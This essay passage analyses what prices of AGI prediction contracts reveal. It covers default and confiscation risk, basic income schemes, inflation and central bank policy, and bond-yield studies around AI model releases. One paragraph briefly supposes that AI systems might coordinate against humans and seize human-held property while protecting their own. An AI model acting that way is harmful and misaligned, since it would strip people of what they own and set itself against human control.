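Governments that break promises to investors may struggle to borrow later. After Portugal repudiated some of its bonds in 1834, bondholders organised a boycott that made new Portuguese loans hard to sell in France. Portugal reached an agreement with them only in 1891, to make borrowing easier again. Russia's settlement in 1996 had the same motive.

The punishment isn't very reliable. Oosterlinck cites research finding that countries that defaulted in the 1930s borrowed on no worse terms in the 1970s, although another study found that countries with rescheduled loans paid more. The threat also works only on borrowers. Companies and governments have a strong reason to treat investors well while they are still raising money to build data centres, but that reason may disappear once the proceeds from one AGI data centre can fund the next. The protection is therefore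 strongest around when AGI arrives, which is also when most AGI contracts would pay.

AI systems might also want stable property rights, because they would need to trade with each other and a system that confiscates from humans might later confiscate from weaker AI systems. Guive Assadi has suggested giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal order. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses Beren's comparison with the aristocracy to describe a peaceful outcome in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit.

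Mowshowitz objects that AI systems could protect their own property without protecting ours. This seems right if they can easily tell the two apart and coordinate against humans. It's less convincing if ownership is thoroughly mixed, with humans holding shares in companies that AI systems also own, because taking the humans' shares would disrupt everyone's business. A LessWrong comment adds that the most dangerous AI may come from armies and police forces, whose main job is to defend the existing system.

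### Taxes, gifts and guaranteed incomes

Private wealth could be taken to varying degrees, from ordinary taxes to total seizure. Mowshowitz calls aggressive taxation of wealth the "nice" case of not respecting private property. Trammell and Patel consider a highly progressive worldwide capital tax, which would take part of large fortunes but might hardly touch someone with $1,000 in winnings. That person would notice what the government did with the revenue much more than the tax itself.

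In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing money raised by governments, arranging them by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital. They leave aside how governments would raise the money.

| Proposal, from least to most control | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners |
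| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | The owners, under laws and taxes that voters influence |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Each citizen, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that the owner can redirect, shut down or destroy | Each citizen, physically |

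Control matters because a government could stop paying a basic income, and people without valuable labour would have nothing to withhold in response. A kill switch would let them turn off their machines, much as workers stop work during a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks. They include it mainly to show how far the idea of control can be taken.

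They also think the fear of losing a basic income may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is good evidence that such payments can last, though today's pensioners vote and have working children who expect pensions of their own.

L Rudolf L calculates that American billionaires could give every person on Earth $500,000 by donating 1% of their wealth if that wealth first doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase. This would take eight years in an economy that doubled every six months. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such philanthropy.

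None of these payments voids an AGI contract, but they can make its payout much less useful. In the world of mass job loss, the bookkeeper lived on $12,000 a year and had a k of 4.2 with curvature 1. If a basic income restored the old $50,000, k would fall to 1, and the bookkeeper's price for YES, with a 40% belief in AGI, would fall from 74 cents to 40 cents. If it paid $200,000, k would be 0.25 and the price would be 14 cents. Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, would have a similar effect. Basic capital might lower the price less if people couldn't sell their shares, because someone with plenty of assets and little cash could still find $1,000 useful.

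### What the risk of non-payment does to the price

In a future where claims are void, another dollar of winnings does its owner no good, so k is 0. Most traders will think this is possible but not certain. Let q be the chance that claims are void if AGI arrives, and let k₁ be the value of k in the AGI futures where claims are honoured. Then

k = (1 − q) × k₁.

The table gives the price of YES for two traders who both give AGI a 40% probability. For the first trader, a dollar would be worth the same with or without AGI, provided the exchange pays. The second trader is the unemployed bookkeeper.

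| Chance that claims are void if AGI arrives | YES price, k₁ = 1 | YES price, k₁ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 cents | 74 cents |
| 25% | 33 cents | 68 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 58 cents |
| 90% | 6 cents | 22 cents |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even the bookkeeper, who would need the money badly, pays nothing in the last row, and being surer of AGI wouldn't change that.

If a government takes only part of the payout, k falls in proportion. A trader who expects to keep 70% of the winnings, and whose life is otherwise unchanged, has a k of 0.7 and would pay 32 cents. Taxes that apply equally to YES and NO winnings cancel out, so only an extra tax that comes with AGI counts.

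A broad seizure usually reduces the trader's other wealth too. Suppose a new regime takes half of everything, leaving the trader with half the payout and half as much to live on. With curvature 1, these effects cancel, and YES is worth the full 40 cents. With curvature 2, each remaining dollar matters four times as much, so k is 2 and the trader would pay 57 cents. Partial seizure can therefore raise the price of YES, as long as the winner still receives something.

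The failure of an exchange reduces what a winning bet pays, as a tax would. If the exchange is equally likely to collapse with or without AGI, YES and NO lose the same share of their value and k doesn't change. If AGI causes the trouble, only YES loses value. A three-year freeze on withdrawals after AGI, with interest rates at 5%, would cut k from 1 to 0.86 and the price of YES from 40 cents to 37, because YES holders would have to wait for their money while NO holders would be paid on time.

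These losses matter only if they happen before the winner can withdraw and spend the money. If a contract pays within weeks of a company's announcement, a government seizure of private wealth five years later would not affect it. At the historical rate of about one total loss per thousand years, the risk in any one year would lower a 40-cent price by a few hundredths of a cent. To justify a drop to 33 cents, a trader would have to believe that AGI makes total loss before payment about 250 times as likely as it has been in an average year since 1900.

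## What happens to the dollar itself: inflation, deflation and central banks

Even if the exchange pays a winner in full, what the money can buy depends on prices at the time, which AGI could raise or lower.

### More goods for the same spending

The average price equals total spending divided by the quantity that people buy. Suppose an economy produces only bread, 100 loaves a year, and people spend $100 a year on it, so a loaf costs $1. If machines raise output to 1,000 loaves and people still spend $100, a loaf costs 10 cents. Each dollar now buys ten times as much bread, but it also matters less to its owner, who already has ten times as much to eat.

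Elon Musk expects something like this for the whole economy. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that "inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services" and that deflation will be the problem (Kanchwala, *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*). He had earlier guessed that deflation might begin in about three years, because the money supply couldn't grow as fast as the output of AI and robots. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) notes that economists who partly agree with him generally expect prices to rise more slowly, not to fall.

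Musk's ratio ignores how quickly people spend money, but is otherwise the same as the bread arithmetic. Its weak point is the idea that the money supply can't keep up with output, because a central bank can create as much money as it likes. Musk relies on this himself when he suggests that the Treasury send people cheques and "create money in the database". Whether prices fall after AGI therefore depends on policy as well as on how much robots produce.

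### What an inflation target would do

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2% a year. If output grew by 30% in a year, total spending would have to grow by about 33% to meet that target. If the Fed met the target, a dollar would buy as much after AGI as it would have bought without AGI. People would benefit from the extra output through higher dollar incomes, while prices would keep rising slowly.

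The economist Basil Halperin thinks central banks should not try to keep average prices stable when productivity is growing fast. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with David Beckworth, he imagines a town called Davidville with 100 firms. One firm becomes more productive, so its product should become cheaper relative to everything else. If the town's central bank insists on a stable average price, the other 99 firms have to raise their prices to offset that firm's price cut.

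If the productive firm's product should cost half as much as the others, for example, then to keep the average price stable, the other 99 firms must raise their prices by 0.5% and the productive firm must cut its price by slightly less than half. Changing prices costs money. Walmart pays people to replace price tags, and the owner of a small business has to spend time working out new prices. It would be cheaper for only the productive firm to change its price, even though the average price would then fall.

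The argument is strongest when AI reaches some firms long before others. If productivity rose equally at all 100 firms overnight, no firm would need to change its price to keep the average stable. But wages would have to rise quickly, and they are also slow to adjust. Halperin says that letting prices fall when productivity rises is also the better policy in models with sticky wages, fixed debts or slow-moving information.

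He therefore prefers a central bank that keeps total spending, or wages, on a steady path. The economist George Selgin made the case for this in *Less Than Zero*. Selgin's main point is that falling prices do harm when spending collapses, because incomes shrink while debts don't. When prices fall because goods have become cheaper to make, incomes hold up and people can still pay their debts. elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes how Beckworth applies the idea to a future in which AGI raises growth to 6% a year. If spending grew by 4% a year, prices would fall by almost 2% a year. Growth also drove deflation after the US Civil War, a precedent that the monetary historian Bryan Cutsinger discussed alongside AI on the podcast Macro Musings (2025).

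The choice between these policies could greatly change the price of an AGI contract. Suppose traders think AGI has a 40% chance of happening, and that it would make everyone's consumption ten times what it would otherwise have been.

| What the central bank keeps on its old path | Prices, compared with no AGI | k, curvature 1 | YES price | k, curvature 2 | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | The same | 0.1 | 6 cents | 0.01 | 1 cent |
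| Total spending | A tenth | 1 | 40 cents | 0.1 | 6 cents |

Both rows assume the same technology, abundance and belief about AGI. With curvature 1, changing only the central bank's rule moves the contract's price from 6 cents to 40 cents. The Fed currently targets inflation, so the top row is the better guide if AGI comes soon and the Fed hits its target.

### Why the Fed could miss

*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, simulates how a central bank should respond when productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years. In the simulation, the bank sets interest rates using a version of a formula called the Taylor rule. It starts from the "natural rate", the interest rate that keeps saving and investment in balance, then raises rates when inflation or output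 is too high and lowers them when either is too low.

If the extra growth surprises people every year, costs and inflation fall, and the rule cuts the interest rate by about 0.75 percentage points. If everyone sees the growth coming, inflation falls about as much, but the rule raises the rate by about 0.5 points. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of that money now, before the economy can produce the extra goods, and a higher rate leads them to wait.

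In the simulation, if people expect the growth but the central bank waits until it sees inflation to respond, inflation ends up much higher and the bank eventually has to raise rates further than if it had acted at the start. A central bank that dismissed forecasts of AGI while households and companies acted on them would be making this mistake.

Fed governor Christopher Waller doubted that people bring their spending forward that much. The Chicago economists then added households living pay cheque to pay cheque, about a third of the total, and found the same pattern. Their result is a good guide to the direction of the error, but one extra point of growth is far below the 30% that Halperin uses as a benchmark for transformative AI.

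Some of the inflation has already arrived. US consumer prices rose by about 4% in the year to October, according to an estimate in *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026). Petrol and tariffs contributed, but several Fed officials also blame data centres for driving up demand for chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Fed chair Kevin Warsh has argued that AI will let the economy grow without worsening inflation. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) calls this a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation.

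*Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) describes how the awkward period could get worse. Companies may become less efficient at first while they reorganise around AI, even as investors bid up the shares of AI firms. The economy would then have both rising costs and a fragile stock market, and a central bank can't fix both with one interest rate.

If this happens whether or not AGI arrives, it doesn't change k, but it makes both kinds of contract less attractive than an asset that keeps up with prices.

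The Fed could also err in the other direction, by keeping interest rates too high. A widely read February 2026 essay by the firm Citrini imagined companies replacing office workers with AI, the workers cutting their spending, and companies responding to weak sales by automating even more. Halperin wasn't convinced, because the income from what companies produce has to go to someone. But he thinks a central bank that kept rates too high during the transition could cause needless unemployment of this kind. Prices would then fall because people were spending less, rather than because goods had become abundant.

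Normally a central bank struggles to fight deflation because it can't cut interest rates far below zero. This is less of a problem if growth is very fast, because the natural rate will be high. Halperin, commenting online as basil.halperin, points out that an interest rate of 5% with deflation of 25% is a real rate of 30%. A central bank has plenty of room to cut in an economy that can support such a rate, but it might have almost none in a slump where frightened people save as much as they can.

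### When the government needs money

A government might prefer inflation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models several futures, and in the one with transformative AI, the share of total income that comes from human work shrinks towards zero. This would be a problem for any government that relies on taxing wages.

Suppose a government taxes wages at a made-up rate of 30% and income from capital at a made-up 15%. When workers earn $60 of every $100 and owners of capital earn the rest, the government collects $24. If owners of capital earned the whole $100, it would collect $15, while millions of people needed support. Output would have to grow by 60% to bring revenue back to $24, unless the government raised its tax on capital.

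It would also have debts to service. Going by the figures in CFR's *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, US growth would have to double from about 2% a year to about 4% for a decade just to keep the debt steady relative to national income. That assumes the real interest rate stays at 1.4%. Halperin expects interest rates to rise at least as much as growth does. If they rise by the same amount, new borrowing is no easier to sustain than before, though faster growth still helps with old debt at fixed rates.

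Inflation of 50% a year for three years would reduce the real value of that old, fixed debt by 70%, while deflation of 5% a year over the same period would increase it by 17%. Fortune (2026) adds that the relief from inflation is temporary, because lenders start demanding higher interest.

Elon Musk's proposal for a universal high income could produce inflation even if nobody intends it. In April 2026 he said that the income should come as federal cheques, and promised that output would grow faster than the money supply, so there would be no inflation. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down but argues that the cheques would discourage people from working. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, who studies basic incomes, calls Musk's inflation forecast possible but naive.

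Suppose the cheques raise total spending by 65% in a year. If output doubles that year, prices fall by about 18%, and Musk is right. If output grows by 10%, which would still be extraordinary, prices rise by 50%. The danger is that job losses and cheques come before the robots' output.

Some prices could rise even if Musk is right that prices will fall on average. Robots can't make more land, and Henry George School's *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?* warns that cash payments could push up land prices. A winner's payout might therefore buy more than expected if they want a new car, but less if they want a house with a garden.

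Inflation could reach 50% only if the Fed abandoned its target or lost the power to pursue it. There was little sign of either in 2026. Warsh pledged in October to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026), and in November many of the Fed's policymakers signalled support for higher rates. But the Fed has not yet had to control inflation while the government's main source of tax revenue was disappearing.

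### Cash and shares when prices rise

Someone with $100 in cash before three years of 50% inflation can afterwards buy what $30 buys today.

Shares and physical capital usually hold up better because they are claims on things that sell at the new prices. If a company's prices and costs all rise by 50% a year for three years, so do its profits, and a $100 share might end up at about $338, which buys what $100 buys today. But a 20% tax on the gain would leave the owner with $290, worth $86 in today's money, even though the share gained no real value. Share prices can also fall for other reasons, such as price controls or a slump.

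An AGI contract ties its holder to dollars only until it pays. A winner can then buy shares, so later inflation needn't do much damage. If the money comes a month after AGI, even 50% annual inflation would raise prices by only 3.4% in that time, and a contract worth 40 cents would lose about a cent of its value. The loss is serious only if prices jump suddenly or the payout is slow. Contracts that paid in shares would avoid the problem.

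Halperin also mentions a possibility from an old paper by the economist Fischer Black. If payment technology were good enough, shoppers could pay for groceries with small fractions of an index fund share and never hold dollars. The dollar might then lose some of its value because fewer people wanted to hold it, unless the Fed took dollars out of circulation.

### What $100 buys, and what that does to k

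Suppose AGI arrives and a winning contract pays $100 three years later, on the date NO would otherwise have paid. Without AGI, inflation stays at 2%.

| Yearly change in prices after AGI | What $100 buys, in today's money | The price level's part of k |
|---|---|---|
| 5% deflation | $117 | 1.24 |
| 2% inflation | $94 | 1 |
| 50% inflation | $30 | 0.31 |

The last column divides what $100 buys with AGI by what it buys without it.

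The other part of k comes from g, the number by which AGI multiplies the holder's consumption of actual goods. With B for the figure in the last column,

k = B × g^(−γ).

The next table gives the price of YES for three traders with curvature 1 who all believe that AGI has a 40% chance.

| Yearly change in prices after AGI | Consumption unchanged | Consumption ten times as high | The bookkeeper, on $12,000 instead of $50,000 |
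|---|---|---|---|
| 5% deflation | 45 cents | 8 cents | 77 cents |
| 2% inflation | 40 cents | 6 cents | 74 cents |
| 50% inflation | 17 cents | 2 cents | 47 cents |

The incomes in the last column are in constant prices, which means the bookkeeper's benefits are assumed to keep up with inflation. If all of a trader's income were fixed in dollars, inflation would make the trader poorer as well as reducing what the payout could buy. With curvature 1, these two effects would cancel, as they did when a new regime took half of everything, and YES would again be worth 40 cents.

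Moving across a row usually changes the price more than moving down a column. The main exception is extreme inflation. The household in Chen's model of AI shares, which a singularity makes poorer, would pay 68 cents for YES at steady prices but only 40 cents with 50% inflation, even though it needs insurance just as much. AI shares would still protect it if their dividends kept up with prices.

A forecast of the price level is little help in working out g, because the two depend on different things. Prices depend on how fast spending grows compared with output, which central banks and governments can influence. A person's consumption depends on their job, what they own and what the government gives them. Deflation of 5% a year could come from abundance that everyone shares, in which case YES might be worth 8 cents. It could also come from a slump like Citrini's, and then the bookkeeper would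 pay 77 cents for YES.

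## What bond and stock prices show so far

US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so each payment buys about the same amount of goods whatever happens to the dollar's value. Their price today depends on how much investors expect those goods to matter to them later. If investors expect AGI to make extra consumption nearly useless, or to leave nobody alive to enjoy it, they should pay very little for TIPS that mature after AGI arrives.

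A low bond price means a high interest rate. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 2% a year if it costs $82 today, and about 7% if it costs $50. So if many investors expected AGI to change what wealth is worth, long-term real interest rates should reflect that.

### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save, so fewer people want to lend and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

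In the simplest model, which has no uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × (yearly growth in consumption).

Here ρ is people's impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is curvature, as before. Chow and his co-authors set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to today's rate in rich countries. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%, or 61% if γ is 2. Raising the yearly chance of extinction by 5 percentage points would add 5 points to the interest rate in either case.

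Uncertainty pulls the other way, because people save more when they might turn out poor. If growth follows a standard bell-shaped pattern, the formula becomes

r = ρ + γ × (average growth) − ½γ² × (variance of growth).

Suppose people expect growth to average 5%, with curvature 2 and ρ at 1%. With no uncertainty, the interest rate would be 11%. If growth typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, the rate falls to 9%, and if it differs by 20 points, the rate falls to 3%. Interest rates could therefore be quite ordinary even if people expected AI to bring fast growth, as long as they were unsure enough about it.

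There is decent evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and led people to save more and spend more on education. Another study found that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies look at people facing their own deaths rather than everyone's, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how a shared fear of extinction would affect interest rates.

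### Growth and interest rates in 89 countries

Chow and his co-authors needed real interest rates to test the link with growth. Real rates are hard to measure because most bonds pay fixed sums of money. Earlier researchers often estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow's team used inflation-protected bonds where they existed. Elsewhere they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years, using surveys that covered 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk of default.

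Where inflation-protected bonds existed, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger survey sample, the figure was only 0.19 points. They trust comparisons of changes more, because errors in measuring a country's default risk affect them less. When a country's expected growth rose by one point, its real rate rose by 0.53 points on average across their measures, with estimates from about 0.2 to 1. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a June 2026 version of the work again finds that medium-term real rates rise with expected growth and with the growth that later occurs.

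The relationship had the same sign in every regression, but expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in interest rates and at most 10% of the variation in their changes. Countries' growth forecasts differ by only a few percentage points, but transformative AI might add 29. If real rates still rose by the average 0.53 points for each point of expected growth, they would rise by about 15 points. That is half of what the simple equation gives with curvature 1, but it would still be obvious.

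Interest rates have not so far reflected an expectation that transformative AI will arrive soon. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or markets are badly underestimating it. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

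Another possibility, which matters more for AGI contracts, is that investors might expect AGI fairly soon but also expect an extra dollar to remain about as useful as before. The paper lists cases where growth wouldn't raise interest rates. New goods might keep marginal utility high, as in Trammell's example, or people might care only about how much they consume compared with others. In those cases, k would be close to 1 and bonds would barely react to AGI.

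### Yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on government borrowing, ageing populations and much else, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. They used 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major new versions of their main models, starting with ChatGPT in November 2022 and ending in December 2025.

Long-term yields fell around the releases. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and was still there six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the decline. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outsiders sometimes get early access to models, which may partly explain the timing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

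Bond yields move all the time, so a pattern across 30 dates could be luck. The paper checks this in two main ways. The first test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and counts how often they produce a movement as extreme as the real one. The second keeps the release dates but shifts the yield history backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it uses fewer releases.

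They also separated good news from bad, using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system would appear. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13.

The table gives p-values, the probabilities of seeing movements at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They are already adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

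| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is much stronger for releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. It is also stronger in the shorter window, which includes less unrelated news. A further test ranked the releases by how far forecasts moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings were clearly correlated in the 15-day window (p = 0.003) but not in the 30-day window (p = 0.441).

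Other events could have moved yields at the same time. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the releases of GPT-4 and the first Claude in March 2023. The results barely changed when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single date. Their direction stayed the same when any three were dropped, though they were sometimes not statistically significant. The pattern at longer maturities also remained after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

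People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covered only AI releases from 2023 and 2024, and a 2025 blog post about it answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously. Both answers make some sense. Bond yields moved when AI news arrived, which suggests that bond investors care about it, but the move was in the opposite direction from what should happen if investors expected great wealth or extinction.

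### Shorter windows and open models

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, worry that a window of several weeks includes too much other news, so they used three days around each of 26 releases. They also corrected the date of one Google model, which the earlier list had placed seven weeks late, and tried to separate the natural rate from the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds.

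Estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during the AI windows, depending on the model used. That supports the direction Andrews and Farboodi found. But the same estimates rose by a bit over one point from their lows in 2020 and 2021. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of that rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. The unexplained part might reflect AI news that arrived between releases, though most of the increase happened between 2021 and 2023, when few investors were thinking about AGI.

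The results also depend on which models are included. Almost all the releases in these studies were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When all the releases were pooled, the effect was roughly zero.

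The difference in how yields moved around open and closed releases is hard to explain by technology alone, because the two kinds of model work in much the same way. Björkegren checked whether performance, distance from the frontier or having a Chinese developer could account for the difference, and found that licensing mattered most. One explanation is that open models spread the gains more widely. If ordinary savers expect to share in those gains, they have less reason to save, and yields rise. The two kinds of release may also have happened to coincide with different bond market conditions. The increase in yields around open releases was less robust than the difference between open and closed releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

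### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi found that the interest rates bond prices imply for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. The simple model allows only a few explanations for this. With curvature 2, expected yearly growth could have fallen by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or consumption without limit, could have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Changes in uncertainty seemed to contribute very little.

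If investors came to expect less growth from AI, they would also expect AGI to enrich them less, and k would rise towards 1. k would also rise if they came to think extreme outcomes were less likely, because a payout is useless if those outcomes happen. But it would be strange for investors to draw either conclusion from news that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

Over 30 releases, the falls add up to 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth or 2.93 percentage points of yearly risk of an extreme outcome. A probability can't drop below zero, so unless other news kept pushing the risk back up, investors must have started with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of such an outcome, or about 59% over 30 years. Hardly any bond investor would have put the chance that high in 2022. The paper calls its model's assumptions implausible and turns to other explanations.

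**Gains that go to shareholders.** Caleb Maresca's 2026 model has people who own risky assets and people who don't. AI makes the owners richer, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose income. They want safe savings more than ever, so yields fall even as the economy booms. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* he finds that the extra yearly return on shares over safe assets goes from 6% to more than 20%, and that yields fall slightly at every maturity. This is the bookkeeper and the landlord again, on a national scale. The bondholders' k is above 1 and the shareholders' k is below 1, so the price of YES depends on which of them trade it. (Maresca's earlier model, where households race to be rich before AI arrives, has interest rates rising instead.)

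The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI raises the wealth of people who save a large part of it, and that their extra saving pushes down interest rates. Everyone's consumption could still rise, so k could be below 1 for nearly everybody even as yields fell. It might not be far below 1 for the rich, though, because people who like having wealth as well as spending it still value an extra dollar after they run out of things to buy.

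**Safer government debt.** Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron point out that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the US government more likely to repay its debts in full. Treasury yields would then fall because the bonds had become safer. This could happen without any change in k, and faster growth would tend to put k below 1.

Some evidence counts against safer debt as the main cause. The price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases. Corporate bond yields also fell, even though companies don't collect taxes. Christensen and Rudebusch also found a fall in the natural rate, which this explanation doesn't predict. The other two explanations are harder to test. Maresca's seems to fit Björkegren's result best, since profits from closed models are most likely to stay with shareholders, but he didn't develop his explanation to account for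 that contrast.

None of the explanations accounts for yields failing to rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi plausibly suggest that the releases behind those moves weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the probability rose by 1.3 points on average around releases that brought the main forecast forward, and it still rose by 0.5 points around those that pushed it back.

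### What AI investment adds

Companies' spending gives a more optimistic picture of growth than bond yields do. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026) used an economic model to estimate how much growth would justify large US technology companies' investment in AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the investment and the industry's own forecasts imply high but very uncertain GDP growth.

Albrecht thinks AI hardware must earn a 33% yearly return, so $100 billion of chips would have to bring in about $33 billion a year after running costs. Companies that keep buying chips must expect customers to pay for a lot of AI.

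High expected growth can coexist with low interest rates if uncertainty is large enough, as in the example where 5% growth went with a 3% rate. People in the two markets may also have different expectations. The managers who order chips are a small group who believe in AI, while bondholders include pension funds and foreign governments that may hardly think about it. A company might also build data centres to keep up with a rival, regardless of how fast it expects the economy to grow.

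AI investment could push interest rates up by itself, because it increases the demand for loans during the boom. A 2026 Reuters column reports a growing consensus that AI will raise the natural rate of interest, citing Barclays and the Institute of International Finance. An investor could accept that argument without believing that money will be worth more or less after AGI.

### Why share prices can't settle it

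A share's price depends on both the profits investors expect and the value they place on a dollar when those profits arrive. The price alone doesn't show how much each contributes, so high prices for AI shares are not clear evidence that investors expect AGI to be profitable.

Take a made-up AI share that pays $100 on a single future date if AGI hasn't arrived, and a safe bond that pays $100 on that date either way. The chance of AGI is 20%. Leaving out the cost of waiting, the share is worth

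0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × k × (payment with AGI).

| What investors expect from AGI | Share pays | k | Share price | Bond price | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large profits, money as useful as before | $600 | 1 | $200 | $100 | 20 cents |
| Modest profits, money badly needed | $200 | 3 | $200 | $140 | 43 cents |
| Enormous profits, money hardly needed | $6,000 | 0.1 | $200 | $82 | 2 cents |

In every row, the share costs $200 and investors give AGI a 20% chance, yet an AGI contract could cost anywhere from 2 to 43 cents. The middle row resembles Chen's model, in which households bid up AI shares as insurance.

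The bond price does differ between the rows, because a bond pays the same sum with or without AGI. This is why Andrews and Farboodi concentrated on bonds. They also looked at shares, and found that neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, moved unusually for long around the releases.

Share prices have other problems as a guide. The company that builds AGI may not be publicly traded, and even if it is, it might give its profits away or lose them to a government. Chow and his co-authors agree with Trammell and Patel that share prices could fall while dividends rise. If AGI multiplies everyone's consumption and all dividends by ten, each dollar of dividends matters a hundredth as much with curvature 2, so the larger dividends are worth a tenth of what the ordinary dividends would have been.

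### What bond yields imply for an AGI contract

Bonds and AGI contracts together can, in principle, separate belief from k. Compare a real bond's price with what it would cost if everyone knew AGI wasn't coming. With π for the probability of AGI by the time the bond pays, the ratio of those prices is

1 − π + πk.

The price of YES depends on k and π in a different way, so two prices are enough to find both. Suppose YES costs 40 cents in a contract on AGI within ten years. The contract pays whichever side wins at the end of the ten years, and doesn't itself affect anyone's wealth. Suppose also that a ten-year real bond would yield 2% if AGI were impossible.

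| k | Belief behind a 40-cent price | Yield on the ten-year real bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 25% | −0.3% |
| 10 | 6% | −2.5% |

The top row describes a world where almost everyone expects AGI and almost nobody expects to need the winnings. Bond yields would be noticeably high in that world. But real ten-year yields in the US were 1.6% at the end of 2022, and long-term Treasury yields averaged only about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation.

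The test is even stronger for contracts that end soon. A contract could trade at 14 cents because traders put the chance of AGI at 62% and k is 0.1. If bondholders held the same views about AGI arriving within a year, one-year real bonds would yield around 130%. Actual yields are nowhere near that, so AGI contracts can't be cheap because the whole financial world expects imminent abundance.

Smaller distortions are harder to rule out, because nobody knows what yields would be without AGI. Suppose the ten-year yield is 2% and the contract costs 40 cents. If the yield without AGI would be 1%, the belief is 46% and k is 0.8. If it would be 3%, the belief is 34% and k is 1.3. The natural rate has risen by one percentage point since 2020 for reasons that remain puzzling, which suggests that this much uncertainty is realistic.

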